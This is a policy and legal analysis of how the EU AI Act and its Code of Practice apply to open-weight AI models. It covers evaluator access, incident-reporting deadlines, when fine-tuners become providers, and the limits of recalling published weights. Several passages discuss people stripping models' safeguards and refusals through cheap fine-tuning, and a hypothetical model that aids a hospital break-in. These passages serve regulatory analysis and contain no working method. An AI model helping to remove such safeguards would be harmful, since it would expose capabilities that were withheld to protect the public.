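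Releasing the weights publicly can meet much of this requirement at once. Evaluators who run the model themselves can read its reasoning, examine its internal calculations and fine-tune it without the developer's permission. Tse and colleagues add that evaluators can attack the model with the same public tools a real adversary would use. The developer of a closed model would have to set up special access for most of this work.

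Evaluators may need more than the downloadable weights. If the developer sells a more capable version through an API, evaluators need access to that version too. If the developer used an unpublished version without refusals for its own tests, the Code requires it to share that version with evaluators. A university may also be unable to afford the servers needed to run a very large model. The Code calls for "adequate free access", so a developer may need to lend hardware or provide a free hosted copy.

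The Code also protects evaluators who follow certain rules from legal or technical retaliation. For example, they must not deliberately use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety. They must also follow the developer's published disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. Evaluators who have downloaded the weights can't lose access by losing an account, as they could with a closed model, so the main benefit for them is protection from legal action.

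### When does monitoring end?

The Code's glossary defines post-market monitoring as lasting from a model's placing on the market until its "retirement", when it is no longer made available there. A hosted model is retired the day the company switches it off, but an open-weight model can remain available from dozens of other sites and cloud companies after its developer deletes the download page.

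The definition doesn't specify who has to stop offering the model. On a narrow reading, monitoring ends when the developer stops offering it. On a broad reading, monitoring continues for as long as anyone supplies the model commercially in the EU, which could be many years after the developer has stopped.

The narrow reading fits the glossary reasonably well, but it conflicts with the lifecycle rule. The European Commission counts use as part of the lifecycle, and the Code's definition of use includes use by "other actors". Under the narrow reading, a provider could also simply delete a page to end a duty meant to track continuing risks. The broad reading also has a problem, because no company can be expected to investigate every copy of an obsolete model forever.

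A sensible, proportionate approach would be for a developer to monitor its model actively while it is among the strongest available for download, then do less as better models replace it. The developer should keep its reporting channels open even after it stops offering the files. The Code's incident reporting covers the model's entire lifecycle and does not mention retirement, so a developer that learns of a serious incident years later should still report it. Signatories must also keep their technical and safety documentation for at least ten years after the model reaches the market.

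### What triggers a new Model Report?

A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Measure 7.6 gives these examples:

- a condition that the original report identified as undermining its conclusion has occurred
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use
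- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- better test methods or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong

The signatory has a "reasonable" time to finish the update after it learns of the problem. If it causes the change itself, however, it must complete the new assessment and report before the change. It must then get the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

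A separate rule requires an update at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models on the market. No update is required if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk.

An open-weight developer may not be able to rely on the first exception indefinitely. Published weights don't change after people download them, but what a model can do also depends on the software around it. Samwald and colleagues list access to new tools and extra computing power as ways a model can change, and nothing in the exception limits it to changes made by the developer. Under the Code's recitals, signatories should also consider other software that they can reasonably foresee people integrating the model into.

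Kestrel, a hypothetical open-weight model, shows the difference. Its developer, a signatory to the Code, published the weights on 1 March 2027. Kestrel scored 34 out of 100 for cyber offence when fully elicited, below the developer's limit of 40 for open release. In July, volunteers published a free program that helps the model plan long tasks.

| Kestrel's score with the new program | What the developer must do |
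|---|---|
| 34 | No six-monthly update, if nothing else has changed |
| 36 | Update the report by 1 September |
| 43 | Update the report within a reasonable time, without waiting for September |

The middle case arises because the duty to update early depends on a "material" change, while the exception from the six-monthly update applies only if the capabilities "have not changed". An increase of two points is probably too small to undermine the case for release, but it is still a change. A developer that runs no new tests can't know which row applies, so it should at least repeat its lighter tests with the best public tools before relying on the exception.

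The six-monthly updates may also stop when the developer releases a stronger model, because Kestrel may no longer be among its most capable. This can happen even if downloads of Kestrel are still rising. The duty to update after a serious incident or a material change still applies.

### One incident from discovery to final report

The Code sets fixed deadlines for signatories to meet the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incidents covers high-risk AI systems and does not address this duty.

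On 10 May 2027, attackers break into a hospital group's network, steal patient records and encrypt the originals. Two patients suffer serious harm because the hospital has to delay their operations. On 1 June a security firm publishes its analysis of a server the attackers abandoned. The server held a modified copy of Kestrel and part of a log in which the model wrote code for the break-in. Kestrel's developer reads the analysis on 3 June and concludes that its model was probably involved.

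The deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, which here is 3 June. They also apply if the developer only thinks it reasonably likely that the model led to the harm. Weekends presumably count, because the Code uses "days" here and "business days" elsewhere.

| Harm | Time limit for the first report | Date | Does it apply here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 5 June | No, the hospital restored its systems |
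| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 8 June | Yes |
| Death | 10 days | 13 June | No |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 18 June | Yes |

The developer should report by 8 June, the earliest deadline that applies. It must provide the required information to the best of its knowledge, but the analysis of causes and any patterns found in monitoring can wait for a later report.

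| Information required | What Kestrel's developer knows |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Approximate dates from the hospital and the security firm |
| Harm and victims | What the hospital has made public |
| Chain of events | Only the steps in the recovered log |
| Model involved | A version of Kestrel, but not who modified it or how |
| Evidence of the model's role | The security firm's analysis |
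| Its own response and its advice to authorities | Known |
| Causes, including the model's inputs and outputs | A fragment of the log, with most of the attackers' instructions missing |
| Related patterns from monitoring | Similar requests on its own API and any matching public derivatives |

A developer that had hosted the model would probably have the attackers' account details and complete logs, and might have noticed the attack on 10 May. Kestrel's developer doesn't break the Code by lacking this information, but it must state in its report what is missing. It should also ask the security firm for a copy of the modified weights, which it could test and compare with public derivatives.

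Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, so the first two are due by 6 July and 3 August. An incident counts as resolved when the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. If that happens on 20 August, the final report is due within 60 days, by 19 October.

The definition of "resolved" refers to adopting corrective measures, not to eliminating the risk, so the developer of an open-weight model should be able to close a case after a serious effort, even though the attackers still have their copy. If "resolved" meant that nobody could repeat the attack, the developer might have to send updates every four weeks for years. Which corrective measures the developer can still take is a separate question.

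The awareness rule also weakens developers' incentive to look for incidents, since those who look less will face fewer deadlines. If the attackers had wiped their server, Kestrel's developer would probably never have had to report anything. The Code partly counters this by requiring signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and companies that build on the model about any direct channels for reporting incidents. Recital (j) is meant to make reporting less daunting by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

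## Who is responsible when others modify the weights?

Someone who modifies a published model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is large. Under Recital 97 of the Act, modifying or fine-tuning a model can turn it into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission requires a "significant change" in how general or capable the model is, or in how much systemic risk it poses. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

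The test applies only to downstream modifiers who act independently of the original provider. If the provider, or a contractor on its behalf, trains the model further, the result counts as the same model. A modifier has duties under Chapter V only if it places the modified model on the EU market, so the rule doesn't cover criminals who modify a model for their own use.

### Where the line falls

A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute, and can't estimate it, uses a fallback value instead.

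| What the modifier knows | Compute above which the modifier becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| The original model's compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that compute |
| Only that it is a systemic-risk model | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) |
| Only that it is another general-purpose model | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the line for that model is about 1.3 × 10^25. Fine-tuning all its parameters on 100 million tokens takes far less:

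6 × 405 billion parameters × 100 million tokens ≈ 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 1/50,000 of the threshold. On the Commission's assumptions about chip speed, the fine-tuning would take about 140 chip-hours and cost $700 at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. Reaching the threshold would take about seven million chip-hours and cost about $36 million.

The Commission made the threshold relative because larger models need more compute for the same amount of training data. When a modifier trains every parameter of a dense model, the parameter count cancels out, so a third of the original compute means a third of the original training tokens, or 5.2 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B.

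Companies that modify a model may not know which fallback value applies. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open, which has 42 billion active parameters, doesn't include a token count, and no public list shows whether it is a systemic-risk model. If it is, a company that can't estimate the original compute could fine-tune the model on about 13 trillion tokens before becoming a provider. If it isn't, the limit is about 130 billion tokens.

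The guidelines also don't address modifications that build on each other. If five companies, one after another, each add 20% of the original compute, together they double the total, but none of them exceeds the threshold.

### Is removing safeguards a "significant change"?

People can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute that would make them providers, which is a third of the compute used to train the original model. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 300 million tokens of biology text, while a third of the original training data would be about 600 times as much. Even the attacker with a million-dollar budget in OpenAI's gpt-oss study could buy less than 3% of the compute needed to reach the threshold for Llama 3.1 405B.

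The broader test might still cover these modifications. One third is only an "indicative criterion", and a significant change in systemic risk is enough even if the model's capabilities stay the same. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes cases in which small fine-tuning runs quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open-weight models. The law firm concludes that a significant change seems possible well below one third.

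The European Commission appears to take a narrower view. In its answers to common questions, it says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines expressly allow a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP to count as general-purpose if it is capable enough, but they contain no similar exception for modifications that use less than a third of the original compute.

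The case for a significant change is stronger when someone adds a dangerous skill than when they remove refusals. If a company uses a modest amount of compute to make a general model much better at breaking into networks, the model's capabilities have plainly changed. Removing refusals mostly exposes capabilities that the model already had. Whether that changes the model's systemic risk depends on which version it is compared with. It is much more dangerous than the released version, but may be no more dangerous than the version without refusals that the original developer should have tested.

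A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre shows how hard it is to measure such changes. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose scoring the original and modified models on a set of broad capabilities and adding up the absolute differences. The modified model would count as new if the total exceeded a threshold that policymakers would set. A model changed only so that it no longer refuses requests would probably score almost the same as the original. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities do not, but leave a measure of tendencies to future work.

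A court could find that removing safeguards is a significant change, but a modifier who uses well under one third of the original model's training compute has little reason to expect the Commission to argue this.

### What must the original provider foresee?

Paragraph 65 of the guidelines explains why large modifications make the modifier responsible. The Commission expects such modifications to change a model's systemic risk significantly, in ways that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" in its own risk assessment, so the modifier has to assess the modified model.

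There are good grounds for keeping most smaller modifications in the original provider's risk assessment, even if it can't foresee the effect of every one. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and Article 55 covers risks from a model's use. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also requires signatories to consider the removal of guardrails, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists fine-tuning among the Code's suggested testing methods. People have already stripped the refusals from thousands of open models, so no provider can plausibly call the removal of guardrails unforeseeable.

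EU product law supports the same conclusion. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), sets out the Blue Guide's test. A modified product counts as new if the change was not foreseen in the initial risk assessment and it creates a new kind of hazard or raises the risk. By analogy, a modification that the original provider foresaw and assessed should remain the provider's responsibility. A provider shouldn't be able to escape that responsibility by leaving an obvious modification out of its assessment, so responsibility has to depend on what the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

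Foreseeing that people will fine-tune a model is easier than predicting the result. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that limits in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. The provider can still carry out the likely modifications itself, measure the results and leave a safety margin for what it missed.

Compute is also a poor guide to what a provider can foresee. Training Llama 3.1 405B on another six trillion tokens of ordinary web text would exceed the compute threshold, though the results might be fairly predictable. A short run on specialist hacking data could have much less predictable results.

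Kestrel, the hypothetical open-weight model from the previous section, shows the gap this leaves. With its refusals removed, Kestrel had a cyber-offence score of 34 in its developer's tests, below the developer's limit of 40 for open release. Someone who removes the refusals therefore produces roughly the model that the developer has already assessed. But suppose a security company trains Kestrel on a large private collection of software flaws, using 1% of the original compute, and the score rises to 55. If the developer could not reasonably have foreseen this, and the Commission applies the one-third test strictly, nobody has to assess the new version before the company releases it. Kestrel's developer must reconsider its risk assessment once it learns of the result, but by then others may have downloaded the modified weights.

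### What a modifier must do above the line

Under Recital 109, the duties of modifiers who become providers should be "limited to that modification or fine-tuning", so they don't have to document the whole original model. They can comply, for example, by adding information about new training data to the existing documentation. The table shows how the Commission applies this.

| Duty | Modifier of an ordinary model | Modifier of a systemic-risk model |
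|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities and product builders | For the modification only, unless the open-source exemption applies | For the modification only |
| Copyright policy and training summary | For data used in the modification | For data used in the modification |
| EU representative | If based outside the EU, unless the open-source exemption applies | If based outside the EU |
| Notification to the Commission | Only if the modified model reaches the systemic-risk threshold | Yes |
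| Safety duties in Article 55 | Only if the modified model is a systemic-risk model | Yes |

A modified model can also cross the systemic-risk threshold, because the original model's compute counts towards its total. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a company that adds more than 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP of training becomes the provider of an ordinary model. If it adds more than 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the total passes 10^25 and the modified model is presumed to be a systemic-risk model. A company planning such a run should notify the Commission before training begins.

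If someone who modifies a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of the modified version, the Commission presumes that this version also has high-impact capabilities, even if the modification itself used less than 10^25 FLOP.

It is less clear whether Recital 109 also limits the safety duties. The recital refers to providers' obligations in general, and the Commission's answers to common questions describe the duties for significant modifications as documenting the changes and new data. But the guidelines apply the limit only to Article 53 and require modifiers of systemic-risk models to meet the duties in Article 55. This makes sense, because examining only the added training can't show how dangerous the modified model is. The modifier has to evaluate the complete model, though it can reuse earlier results that still hold.

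A modifier may have trouble getting those results, because it can download the weights but not the original developer's Model Report or full test data. Signatories to the Code recognise the importance of cooperating with downstream modifiers, so a modifier has grounds to ask for this material but no guaranteed right to all of it.

DLA Piper notes that the August 2027 deadline for older models doesn't extend to companies that become providers by modifying one. A company that modified Llama 3.1 405B enough to become a provider today would have to meet its duties by the time it released the modified model, while Meta would still have almost eight months to comply for the original.

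### Quantised, merged and distilled copies

Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. Pacchiardi and colleagues find that neither compute nor the amount of data is a useful measure of quantisation, because it need not involve any training. A modifier who only quantises a model therefore won't cross the one-third compute threshold.

Quantisation can still affect risk by letting more people run the model. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 200 gigabytes at 4 bits. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold only the smaller version. Quantised copies of popular models are so common that the original provider should expect them and include them in its assessment.

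Merging is harder to classify. Combining two models by averaging their weights takes very little computing power, but the guidelines count the compute used to train the original weights towards the merged model's total. If two separately trained models each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The merged model would exceed the systemic-risk threshold even though neither original model did and merging may have made it worse.

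Most merges combine versions of the same original model, and counting all of each version's training gives absurd results. If a hobbyist merged two lightly fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 405B, counting each copy in full would include Meta's original training twice and treat the second copy as a modification far above the threshold. It would be more sensible to count the shared training once and then add each copy's fine-tuning. The guidelines don't specify which approach to use.

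A company that distils a published model into a student model hasn't modified the original weights, but it is the provider of the student if that model is general-purpose and the company places it on the market. DLA Piper reads the guidelines as requiring the company to count the compute that went into the original model. That reading conflicts with the Commission's annex, which excludes the training of a parent model used in distillation.

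### Product builders and hosting platforms

A company that builds an unmodified model into a product is normally the provider of an AI system, not of the model. The original developer remains responsible for the model, except where it has clearly excluded the EU market. The product builder must follow the rules for AI systems, which depend mainly on what the product is for.

In CERRE's example, a company uses a general-purpose system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the intended purpose, even if it has done no further training. A company that builds such a tool directly from downloaded weights should also become the provider, because it has developed a new system.

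Less specialised products are harder to classify. CERRE asks whether a general assistant becomes high-risk when HR staff use it to summarise or compare CVs. Product builders can reduce the uncertainty by describing intended uses carefully. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's May 2026 draft guidance treats a broadly marketed system as high-risk if its provider doesn't exclude high-risk uses.

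Changes to safeguards are also more likely to trigger new duties under the rules for high-risk systems than under the one-third test for models. CERRE lists replacing guardrails and changing filters among the changes that could require a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A company could therefore trigger new duties by removing filters from a recruitment product, but not by removing refusals from the model inside it, unless removing the refusals also affected the product's compliance.

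These provider duties fall on the developer who uploads the model, not on repositories that only host the files. The same applies to modified versions, so the AI Office has to look to whoever uploaded them. Like a repository, someone who reposts an unchanged copy hasn't developed the model, and the original release has usually already placed it on the market.

A platform that does more than store files can take on other roles. If it offers the model through its own chatbot, it is the provider of that AI system. If it fine-tunes the model before offering it, the test for modifiers applies. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so hosts may also have duties under other EU laws.

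### Should the line be lower?

The main argument for a high threshold is that it spares small developers. Most modifications adapt a model to a language, company or task, and the people making them may have little money and no access to the original training records. *The Stack*'s report on the guidelines, *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that many EU businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models. Because people share so many modified models, a much lower threshold could also give the AI Office far more providers than it could supervise.

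The argument against using compute as the test is that it measures the effort behind a modification, not the danger. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that regulators need experiments to establish how well any such proxy predicts changes in behaviour. They also stress that removing a skill or knowledge is much easier than adding it, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects. The one-third threshold gives modifiers certainty, but the guidelines cite no experiments showing that significant changes begin there.

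Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't solve this. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* puts the consultation draft's threshold at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A company would have reached that by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 5.2 trillion under the final rule. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would still have used less than a tenth of the compute needed to reach the draft threshold. A threshold low enough to cover that run would also cover a great deal of ordinary commercial work.

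A better addition would be a narrow test of the modifier's intent. A company that deliberately removes the refusals from a systemic-risk model and sells access to the result knows what it has changed and profits from it, so it is reasonable to make that company assess the risks. The Commission could adopt this test by clarifying when a change in systemic risk is significant, without lowering the compute threshold for everyone else. The test would need to focus on deliberate removal, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident. It would do little about anonymous or non-commercial uploads, so the original provider would still have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

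## Can a developer still reduce the risk once weights are public?

A developer that finds its published model too dangerous can still limit the harm, but it can do very little about the copies people already have. Kestrel, the hypothetical model from the earlier examples, scored 34 for cyber offence in its developer's tests, below the limit of 40 for open release. Suppose a free planning program raises the score to 43 in July 2027, four months after release. If the dangerous tier starts at 50, Kestrel hasn't reached it, but the model is now over the release limit and its developer would no longer publish it.

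### What the Code and the Act provide for

Under Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory may keep offering a model only while its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or are soon expected not to be, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and assess it again. Kestrel's developer still runs a download page, so the rule applies to it even though most of the downloads have already happened.

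The Commission can ask for similar steps. The European Commission's *Article 93*, the official online copy of the amended provision, allows it to request mitigation once an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the only express condition for these harsher measures is that they are "necessary and appropriate".

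*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman mentioned this power on 11 September 2026, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a question about incidents with OpenAI's agents. OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, so recalling one would be much simpler than recalling Kestrel.

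The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. Withdrawal is any measure aiming to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The AI Act's *Article 3*, a copy that marks the changes, shows that the 2026 amendment kept the definition of recall.

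By analogy, withdrawing Kestrel would mean ending its supply, and recalling it would mean trying to get existing copies deleted or disabled. Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, not on whether it succeeds. EU product law treats ordinary goods the same way, so a manufacturer that recalls a faulty kettle does not break the law merely because some customers keep theirs. The recall definition for AI systems also covers only systems supplied to "deployers", which excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

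### What each remedy achieves

| Remedy | Effect on existing copies | What else it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Removing official downloads | None | Fewer new downloads, especially by casual users |
| Changing the licence for later versions | None | New terms for people who want the later version |
| Publishing a safer version | None, unless people choose to switch | Fewer accidents among careful users |
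| Asking hosts to delete copies | Removes copies from sites that cooperate | Makes the model harder to find |
| Warning authorities | None | Time to prepare and investigate |
| Helping defenders | None | Less harm from every copy, including stolen and modified ones |

Removing a model's download page can achieve little, as Microsoft's WizardLM-2 shows. The team took the models down in April 2024, shortly after release, because it had missed a required toxicity test. Users had already saved the weights and soon posted them elsewhere, as the Apache 2.0 licence allowed.

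Taking the page down can also do some harm, because people who still want the model will get it from strangers who may have tampered with the files. Kestrel's developer should therefore remove the weights but keep the page, with a warning, a contact address and checksums for the original files.

A developer can't use a new licence to withdraw permissions granted under the old one. Apache 2.0's copyright licence, for example, is expressly irrevocable. The developer could instead write a recall clause into the first licence, requiring everyone to delete or replace the model when notified. Honest companies would mostly comply, and the developer would have legal grounds to act against a host that refused. But many companies would hesitate to build a product on a model they might have to delete within days.

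Without such a clause, the developer can only ask hosts to help. Article 93 covers requests to providers, not to repositories. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, hosts risk liability if they know about illegal content and leave it up, but a recall addressed to Kestrel's developer does not clearly make someone else's copy illegal. Large repositories might cooperate voluntarily, but they would have to find the modified versions, many of them under other names, and could do nothing about copies on private drives or file-sharing networks.

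The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that developers who publish or leak weights also effectively cannot shut down the systems that others build with them. For example, a company that has put Kestrel into its own software can keep running it for years.

A safer version would attract ordinary users if it were also better or cheaper, but attackers would keep the old one. The developer has to be careful about which improvements it uses to attract users, because if Kestrel 2 refuses more requests but is much better at programming, someone who removes the refusals will have a more dangerous model than before.

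If the developer publicly warns that a particular program makes Kestrel good at hacking, it also tells attackers which program to use. It would do better to first brief national cybersecurity agencies privately on the test results and the types of attack that improved, then publish the details once defenders have had time to act.

Helping defenders is the most useful remedy because it doesn't require the cooperation of anyone who has a copy. Kestrel's developer could use the model and the planning program to search widely used open-source software for flaws, then report them. Suppose attackers could find 100 flaws with the same tools. If the developer finds 70 of them and maintainers fix 50 before anyone exploits them, attackers have lost half their opportunities. The real gain would be smaller, since a hospital that doesn't install the updates is no safer.

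This counts as mitigation in law, although it leaves the model unchanged. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a measure that reduces either one reduces the risk. The Code's examples of safety measures also include tools that help others mitigate a model's risks.

Defensive work is harder for other risks. Software maintainers can fix a flaw in days, but nobody can protect people against a new pathogen that quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends tighter controls on sensitive biological databases, laboratory equipment and precursor materials, as well as joint exercises for biosecurity and cybersecurity agencies. Governments have to do most of this, starting well before a dangerous model is public. The paper's main suggestion against manipulation is public education, which is even slower.

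### Does the duty lapse if nobody can perform it?

Kestrel's developer has a duty to mitigate systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle but can't retrieve copies of the weights once they are public. The duty might lapse, it might shrink to what is still feasible, or it might mean that the release was unlawful from the start.

EU case law gives some support for a lapse. The Court of Justice recognises the principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, and applied it in *Daimler* (2016) to copies on other people's websites. A Hungarian garage had advertised online as an authorised Mercedes-Benz repairer. When its contract ended, it asked for the advertisement to be removed, but the advertisement stayed online, and other sites had republished it without the garage's consent. The Court held that the garage was not responsible for what independent website operators did on their own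 initiative or against its express request.

A developer could make the same argument about strangers who repost its weights. But the garage was entitled to advertise at the time and had no duty to assess how dangerous the copies might become, whereas a provider of a systemic-risk model has to consider that danger before release.

The Act's preamble also suggests that a developer's duties do not lapse completely once weights are public. *Recital 112* explains that early notification is especially important for models a developer plans to release as open source, because the measures needed for compliance "may be more difficult to implement" after release. That wording makes sense only if the measures are still required then, and *Article 55* has no exception for open releases.

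Recital 112 is about notification and creates no duties of its own. It also weakens the argument that every open release of a systemic-risk model is unlawful, because lawmakers expected some providers to plan such releases and wanted the AI Office to know early, but did not ban them.

The case law best supports the remaining reading, that the developer must do what is still feasible. In *Scuola Elementare Maria Montessori* (2018), the Commission had decided that Italy could not recover unlawful tax relief because its databases lacked the necessary information. The Court held that the Commission should have checked for other ways to recover the money, even in part. By analogy, even if a full recall is impossible, Kestrel's developer has to show that it considered partial measures and took the useful ones.

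EU privacy law has a similar rule for information that is already public. Under Article 17(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that must erase personal data it has published has to take "reasonable steps", given the available technology and the cost, to inform others who are processing the data. It doesn't have to guarantee that every copy disappears.

The words "appropriate" and "proportionate" suggest a lighter duty, but not as light as a developer might hope. Article 55(1)(b) contains neither word. "Appropriate" comes from Article 93 and the Code. The Code's recitals, citing Article 56 of the Act, call for mitigation that is proportionate "to the risks", so a more dangerous model requires more effort, even if that is inconvenient for the developer.

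The general EU principle of proportionality also limits what the Commission can demand, because a measure must be suitable for its purpose and no more burdensome than necessary. Requiring Kestrel's developer to identify everyone who ever downloaded the model would be disproportionate. Asking the ten largest hosts to remove it would take little effort and might help.

### Meeting the duty in advance

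If the developer can do so little after release, it has to do more beforehand. Measure 4.2 requires signatories to ensure that risks "are and will remain acceptable" before they proceed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise argues, without relying on EU law, that irreversibility makes every step before release more important. When deciding whether the risks are acceptable, the developer should therefore assume that a later recall will achieve almost nothing.

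A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let *p* be the probability that a model proves too dangerous after release, *h* the harm it then causes each month, and *t* the number of months until someone stops the harm:

expected harm = *p* × *h* × *t*

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of proving unexpectedly harmful, in which case it would cause one unit of harm a month. If the model is hosted and the developer takes a month to notice the harm and switch it off, the expected harm is 0.05 units. If the model is public and remains a threat for two years, until defences catch up, the expected harm is 1.2 units, or 24 times as much. To bring that down to the hosted level, the developer would have to reduce the 5% probability to about 0.2%. Defensive work can shorten the two years or reduce the monthly harm, but the developer can seldom be sure of either in advance.

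The need to act early also determines when a developer breaks the law. Suppose Kestrel's developer tested the model in March with the best tools available, left a sensible margin, and could not reasonably have foreseen the July program. The release was lawful, and the developer now has to take the feasible remedies. If it had tested Kestrel without any tools because that was cheaper, it would have broken the law by deciding to publish in March, and the AI Office would not need to prove that it could have retrieved the copies in July.

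A developer in the second position can't use its loss of control over the weights as an excuse. In *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* (1970), the Court described *force majeure*, the usual excuse for non-performance, as unusual circumstances outside a trader's control, with consequences the trader could not have avoided despite all due care, except at excessive sacrifice. Losing control of the weights can't meet this test, because the developer chooses to publish them and knows that it will lose control when it does. An unforeseeable jump in the model's abilities might meet it.

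None of these cases concerns AI, and a court could decide differently. Still, this approach is consistent with Recital 112. Open release remains lawful, the duties continue, and the developer bears the consequences of a careless decision it made when it could still have chosen better.

### Is this a ban on open frontier models?

A developer could object that this approach in effect bans open frontier models, because releasing one would be allowed in theory but impossible to justify. The assessment has to assume that people will strip the safeguards, and its safety margin has to cover years of improvements in tools. Frontier models are also the most likely to reach a dangerous tier because they are the most capable.

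The objection is right about some models. If every frontier model could carry out serious cyberattacks once someone removed its refusals, no frontier developer could properly publish its weights. The same model might still be acceptable behind an API, so the rule would favour closed developers, though for the objective reason that they can intervene after release.

But whether release is acceptable depends on how dangerous the model is, not on whether its weights are public. OpenAI released gpt-oss after attacking its own model and concluding that the worst case was tolerable. Developers of models that exceed 10^25 FLOP but are well behind the frontier could also have a strong case for release, and data filtering could strengthen the case for other developers. A model that is too dangerous to release today may become acceptable, with the same weights, when defences improve.

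A developer could also challenge a restriction under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to conduct a business and the freedom of scientific research. Its argument would be reasonable if the Commission had insisted on complete secrecy when vetted access would have been enough. Qureshi and colleagues describe restricting who can access a model as a typical mitigation under Article 55, so a narrower release would not be unusual.

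The developer's best argument might be that restricting open weights doesn't work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting them without a supervised alternative pushes people towards foreign providers and informal channels that regulators can't see. It also points out that attackers can fine-tune some closed models through an API, so withholding weights removes only part of the risk.

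The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million in restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. These examples concern evasion of hardware export controls and use of tools that are already easy to reach, so neither shows what would happen if a developer declined to publish a new frontier model. People can't smuggle weights that nobody has published or stolen, and the provider of a fine-tuning API can detect an attack and close the account.

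Gomes would rather allow wide distribution and put controls in the hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running. This could eventually make recalls more realistic, since chips might block a withdrawn model. It won't help with Kestrel, because attackers can use the many existing chips that lack such controls. Gomes treats older hardware as a problem to solve during the transition.

### What openness is worth

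Even critics of open frontier models accept that open weights have large benefits. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), which argues for keeping frontier weights private, lists private use on local machines, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research, independent audits and less dependence on a few companies.

The economic benefit of open-weight AI is hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2021 Commission study that valued open source at €65–95 billion a year for the EU economy, and another estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national GDP in the long run. Neither measured open-weight AI. They acknowledge that direct evidence is limited and infer that open-weight AI may bring similar benefits. Publicly available code may not have the same economics as a model that costs tens of millions to train, so the figures show at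 most that openness can be valuable.

Gomes's argument about unequal access to computing is stronger. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips used for AI. For most other countries, downloading a trained model is the only practical way to have one they control.

However, this is mainly an argument for small models, because Gomes has in mind versions that run on conventional servers. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which take up about 408 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so a country without specialised chips gains little from downloading it. It would benefit more from a good 30-billion-parameter model, which is much less likely to face the safety duties.

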